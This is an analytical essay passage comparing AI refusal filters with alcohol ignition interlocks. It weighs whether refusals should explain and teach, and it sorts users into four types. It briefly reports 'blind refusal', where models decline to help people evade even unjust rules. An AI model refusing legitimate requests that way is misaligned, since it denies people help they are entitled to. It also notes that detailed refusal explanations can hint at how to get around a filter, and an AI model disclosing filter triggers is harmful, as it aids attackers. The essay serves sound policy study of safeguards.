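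Even if blocked users do reach an unrestricted model, they won't necessarily misuse it. Nearly all drivers with interlocks got the device after an offense, so many of them could resume drink-driving once it is removed. AI filters are much less selective. If Anthropic's account of its latest update is right, most of its earlier blocks stopped harmless requests from people who had no misuse to resume.

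Even a blocked request that did break the rules is weak evidence of bad intent. Rich points out that someone who doesn't want to break a law would normally avoid coming close, for fear of breaking it by accident. If technology makes the violation impossible, that person can act freely and rely on the technology to stop them. A driver might blow into an interlock after two glasses of wine to see whether the car will start. Similarly, a user might ask an AI model a question they aren't sure is allowed, assuming the model will refuse if it isn't.

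This reliance also suggests the best defense of step 5. *Digital Locks and the Automation of Virtue* (Kerr, 2010), a chapter on copyright and the software locks that protect digital works, argues that locks matter for what they permit as well as what they restrict. Some users may come to treat any answer from a model as permission. With a model that answers everything, they would have no check left and could do harm without meaning to. The British drivers who relied on a speed limiter got little practice at controlling their own speed, and AI users may similarly get little practice at judging their own requests.

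A more defensible version of step 5 is that some blocked users will later misuse AI, either because they always wanted to or because they had relied on the safeguard instead of judging for themselves. Nobody has measured how common either case is.

### From "teaching works" to "safeguards should teach"

No study has shown that teaching keeps people from misusing AI after a safeguard is removed. The Facebook results support only the weaker claim that a warning may temporarily reduce some kinds of misuse as long as the platform is still monitoring users.

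One reasonable reply is that even a weak effect may be worth having, because adding two sentences to a refusal takes almost no effort. But the Florida results are a poor guide to what two sentences can achieve, because Florida ordered weeks of therapy for its drivers.

Designers have little research on how to write better explanations for refusals. *Beyond Compliance* (2026), a paper on how refusals might help creative writers, notes that studies have mostly tested explanations based on ethical norms or gaps in the model's training data. Few have tested reasons from the user's own field. A security student, for example, might heed the professional rules on testing other people's systems more than a general statement that hacking is harmful.

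Even if teaching works, blocking may prevent more harm. Ignition interlocks prevent drunk driving mainly while they are installed, so a provider that followed that model but replaced its blocks with explanations would give up the main benefit.

This objection rules out replacing blocks with teaching, but a provider can use both. The argument for teaching supports only adding it to a block, as long as the addition does no harm.

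### Convicted drivers and anonymous users

Drivers with an ignition interlock are usually known by name and have a conviction, and they take breath tests every day. Most AI users have not been accused of anything and never run into a block, and providers often don't know who they are.

Users can learn only a limited amount from refusals, because most never see a refusal message and the others may see one only once or twice. A provider also can't order people into treatment as Florida does, because they can leave the service. Schools and employers probably have a better chance of teaching people in general to use AI responsibly.

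Rich regards a court-ordered interlock as an ordinary crime-control measure because a court has already convicted the driver. A device in every car needs a different justification because it restrains people who have done nothing wrong. AI safeguards are more like the device in every car, but Rich's argument is about governments, and a private company has more freedom to decide what it sells.

In *Punitive and preventive justice in an era of profiling* (2019), the legal scholars Beyleveld and Brownsword argue that a state should restrict particular people or groups to prevent crime only if it has evidence beyond all reasonable doubt that the person restricted would otherwise have committed a crime. That person should also be able to demand an explanation and challenge the restriction.

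No AI filter could provide that level of proof, and requiring it would be odd, because a company that declines to answer a question usually takes away much less than a state that restricts someone's movements. The right to an explanation is easier to apply to AI filters. Many blocked users have done nothing wrong, so a provider arguably owes them an explanation and a way to object, whether or not they learn anything from it.

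Rich is more willing to accept mistakes. He recommends setting the breath-testing device in every car slightly below the legal limit, which would stop a few drivers who are just under the limit in order to catch more who are just over it. He accepts this trade because stopping a car is much less serious than convicting an innocent person. He is more cautious about speech, since a filter required by the US government could violate the Constitution if it also blocked lawful material. The more an AI safeguard controls what people can read or write, the less the comparison with a breath test can justify mistaken blocks.

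### When one success is enough

Most drunk trips end without a crash, so a program that prevents half of those trips will prevent about half the harm. But a single act of some kinds of AI misuse, such as an attack with a biological weapon, could cause a catastrophe. For these, the chance that anyone succeeds matters more than the number of people who try.

In an invented example, ten people a year try to use an AI model for such an attack, and each has a 5% chance of success without a safeguard. Blocking cuts that chance to 0.5%. Teaching persuades three of the ten to give up, which is a generous assumption. A detailed explanation of why the filter blocked a request persuades just as many, but it also helps the other seven get around the filter, which doubles their chance of success to 1%.

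| Safeguard | People who keep trying | Chance of success for each | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 5% | 40% |
| Teaching only | 7 | 5% | 30% |
| Blocking only | 10 | 0.5% | 5% |
| Blocking with a general explanation | 7 | 0.5% | 3% |
| Blocking with a detailed explanation | 7 | 1% | 7% |

Teaching users adds little to a good block here. The detailed explanation is worse than no explanation, even though it persuades three attackers to stop.

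A provider can reduce this risk by explaining the rule but not how it detects violations. For example, it can tell a user that the answer could help someone make a weapon but not name the phrase that triggered the filter, because naming the phrase would show an attacker what to change.

The general explanation doesn't help people with legitimate requests rephrase them. That drawback is easy to accept for weapons but much harder to justify for fiction or homework, where a detailed explanation is unlikely to help anyone do serious harm.

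### The moral case for leaving people a choice

Some legal scholars think that taking away the choice to do wrong is a loss, even if it prevents harm. Kerr argues that if the state endorsed digital locks and they spread everywhere, people would become less able and less willing to develop practical wisdom, the good judgment about particular situations that he thinks people need to become morally good. For example, someone whose software blocks them from copying a song gets no practice at deciding whether to copy it.

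Brownsword (2006), in *Neither East Nor West, Is Mid-West Best?*, explores the same worry through Anthony Burgess's novel *A Clockwork Orange*, in which a doctor uses aversion therapy on Alex, a violent teenager, to stop him from offending. The prison chaplain objects that Alex can no longer make a moral choice. The doctor replies that he is concerned only with cutting crime. Brownsword mostly sides with the chaplain. He thinks it is better for people to choose to do right, for the right reason, than to be conditioned to do it.

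Brownsword then imagines two communities, East Coast and West Coast. On the East Coast, the state makes rules and punishes people who break them, so citizens can argue about the rules and decide whether to obey. On the West Coast, technology makes wrongdoing impossible. Brownsword is reluctant to choose the West Coast, even if its rulers always try to do what morality requires, because its citizens have no say in the rules and cannot choose whether to behave well.

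The obvious reply is that Alex has victims. If a community lets violent people choose in the hope that they will learn to choose well, other people bear the risk. Brownsword accepts much of this, writing that "before there can be a moral life, there has to be life". Beyleveld and Brownsword also acknowledge that moral education after a crime may come "too little too late" for its victims.

As a compromise, Brownsword considers letting the state use technology only to catch offenders, not to stop them in advance. But if punishment were almost certain, people would obey out of fear rather than because they saw that an act was wrong. The policy would also fail to protect murder victims, and it would keep giving repeat offenders new chances. Brownsword sets out the case for using technology to stop people who have had several chances and abused them all, which is close to the usual justification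 for an interlock.

Alternatively, the state could prevent only the gravest crimes and leave the rest to people's choice. AI providers already do something like this when they put their strictest filters on subjects such as biological weapons. The objection is that the reasons for respecting other people are clearest for grave crimes, so this policy removes the choice where it could teach the most. Brownsword also considers protecting the victims with a kind of impenetrable body armor. Alex could still choose to attack, but he couldn't hurt anyone. Critics might say that he would learn nothing about real wrongdoing.

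Brownsword does not settle the question. For dangerous AI misuse, though, the victims' side seems much stronger, because it is hard to justify exposing people to a real risk of attack so that a potential attacker can develop a better character. Fixing the security flaws that attackers exploit is an equivalent of the body armor, and it protects people whichever AI model an attacker uses.

Blocking may itself teach people. Rich suggests that when hardly anyone can do something, people may come to see it as "not done" and pressure the few who still try. He also thinks the loss of moral education from a device that prevents drunk driving is easy to exaggerate, since the courts would still punish people who got around it or drove recklessly in other ways.

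Hidden controls are more troubling. Beyleveld and Brownsword discuss a thought experiment by the philosopher Shannon Vallor, in which unobtrusive laws guide the citizens of ancient Athens so well that they almost never do wrong but can't explain why what they do is good. Beyleveld and Brownsword don't reject preventive technology on these grounds, but they want people to clearly understand why it is there. In the newspaper column *When preventing crime stunts moral growth*, Rich likewise argues that such technology must work openly, so that people can learn what society considers wrong even when nobody faces punishment. On this view, a provider should choose a visible refusal over a vague answer that looks like cooperation, even if users prefer the vague answer.

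Preventive technology can also stop people from disobeying a bad rule. Beyleveld and Brownsword borrow an example from the writer Evgeny Morozov about Rosa Parks, who refused to give up her seat on a segregated bus in Alabama. She could refuse only because a human driver had to adjust the seating as the bus filled up. A fully automated bus would not have let her take a seat that she would later be told to give up.

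AI models can have a similar fault. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a paper on how models decline requests, cites work by Pattison and colleagues on "blind refusal", in which a model declines to help people evade a rule even if it is unjust or absurd. Explaining the refusal might help the user see that the rule is wrong, but the provider would still need to change what the model refuses.

According to Elon University's *Michael Rich publishes op-ed in The New York Times*, Rich also argues that perfect prevention of most offenses threatens people's right to be free in their thoughts. He accepts that nobody has a right to commit crimes, and he would allow technology to prevent strict-liability offenses, which a person can commit without guilty intent. His concern about freedom of thought applies more to AI than to cars, because people use AI models to explore ideas they never act on. A filter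 that tried to judge a user's intentions would be much more intrusive than a breath test.

These moral arguments have limited force against current AI safeguards. Kerr and Brownsword worry about restraints that cover a whole society, but someone refused by one model can still write the insult by hand or try another model. The arguments are strongest for minor or disputed conduct, where the potential victims have less to lose and the rule itself may be wrong. In those cases, they support using fewer blocks and explaining the ones that remain.

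### Four kinds of user

A provider usually can't tell from a single request whether a user is careless, curious, in the habit of misusing AI or determined to do serious harm. It therefore has to base its first response on how much harm the answer could do, and can adjust later responses as it learns more about the account.

Careless users haven't thought about the harm they could cause. For example, an employee might ask a chatbot for a joke about a colleague's illness to post in a group chat. A block stops that joke, but the employee may mistake the refusal for a malfunction and write something similar. Briefly explaining that the joke could humiliate the colleague has a good chance of working, because the employee had overlooked this and would probably accept it. The explanation would also still apply if they switched to another model. The drivers who learned from a morning lockout that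 they were still over the limit had similarly overlooked a risk. If the possible harm is small, a warning alone may be enough.

Curious users want to know how something works, or what the model will do, and have no plan to act on the answer. Teaching can't reduce misuse among people who never intended any, but it can make blocking less frustrating. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* cites a study by Wester and colleagues in which people found brief denials less useful and more frustrating than refusals that gave information or pointed them elsewhere. If someone asks how a nerve agent kills, the model can safely describe its effects on the body while withholding any help with making it. The provider has to withhold that help from everyone, since a determined attacker could ask the same question. Some curious users will try to get past the filter for the challenge, and a detailed explanation of why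 they were blocked would mostly give them hints on how to do it.

Some users misuse AI habitually, usually for a small benefit, like a shop owner who posts fake reviews every week. They already know the rule, so repeating it is unlikely to achieve much. A block will interrupt them, but they will still have a reason to find another model. The provider's best resource is the account's history, which can show a pattern of misuse, as an interlock's log does. The provider could respond to repeated attempts with a specific warning, then an offer to help with a legitimate alternative, such as a message asking real customers for reviews, and finally a suspension.

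This combination of blocking, teaching and deterrence seems the most promising approach for habitual users, and it resembles the interlock programs that add treatment. But a clean record afterward would be weak evidence that the shop owner had changed, because they may have moved to another service. A student who habitually asks for finished homework needs something different, such as a hint-only tutor with good teaching material.

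Determined users intend serious harm and will work hard to get round a safeguard. Explaining why the harm is wrong is very unlikely to change their minds. Blocking can still deny them the help of the most capable models, slow them down and force them to use methods that are more likely to fail.

Rich warns that the people who get past a preventive device tend to be the most committed offenders, and that police may stop looking for them because the offense has become rare. An AI provider could make the same mistake if it assumed that a fall in blocked requests meant the danger had passed. It would still need to look for the few accounts that get through, close them and report serious threats to the authorities.
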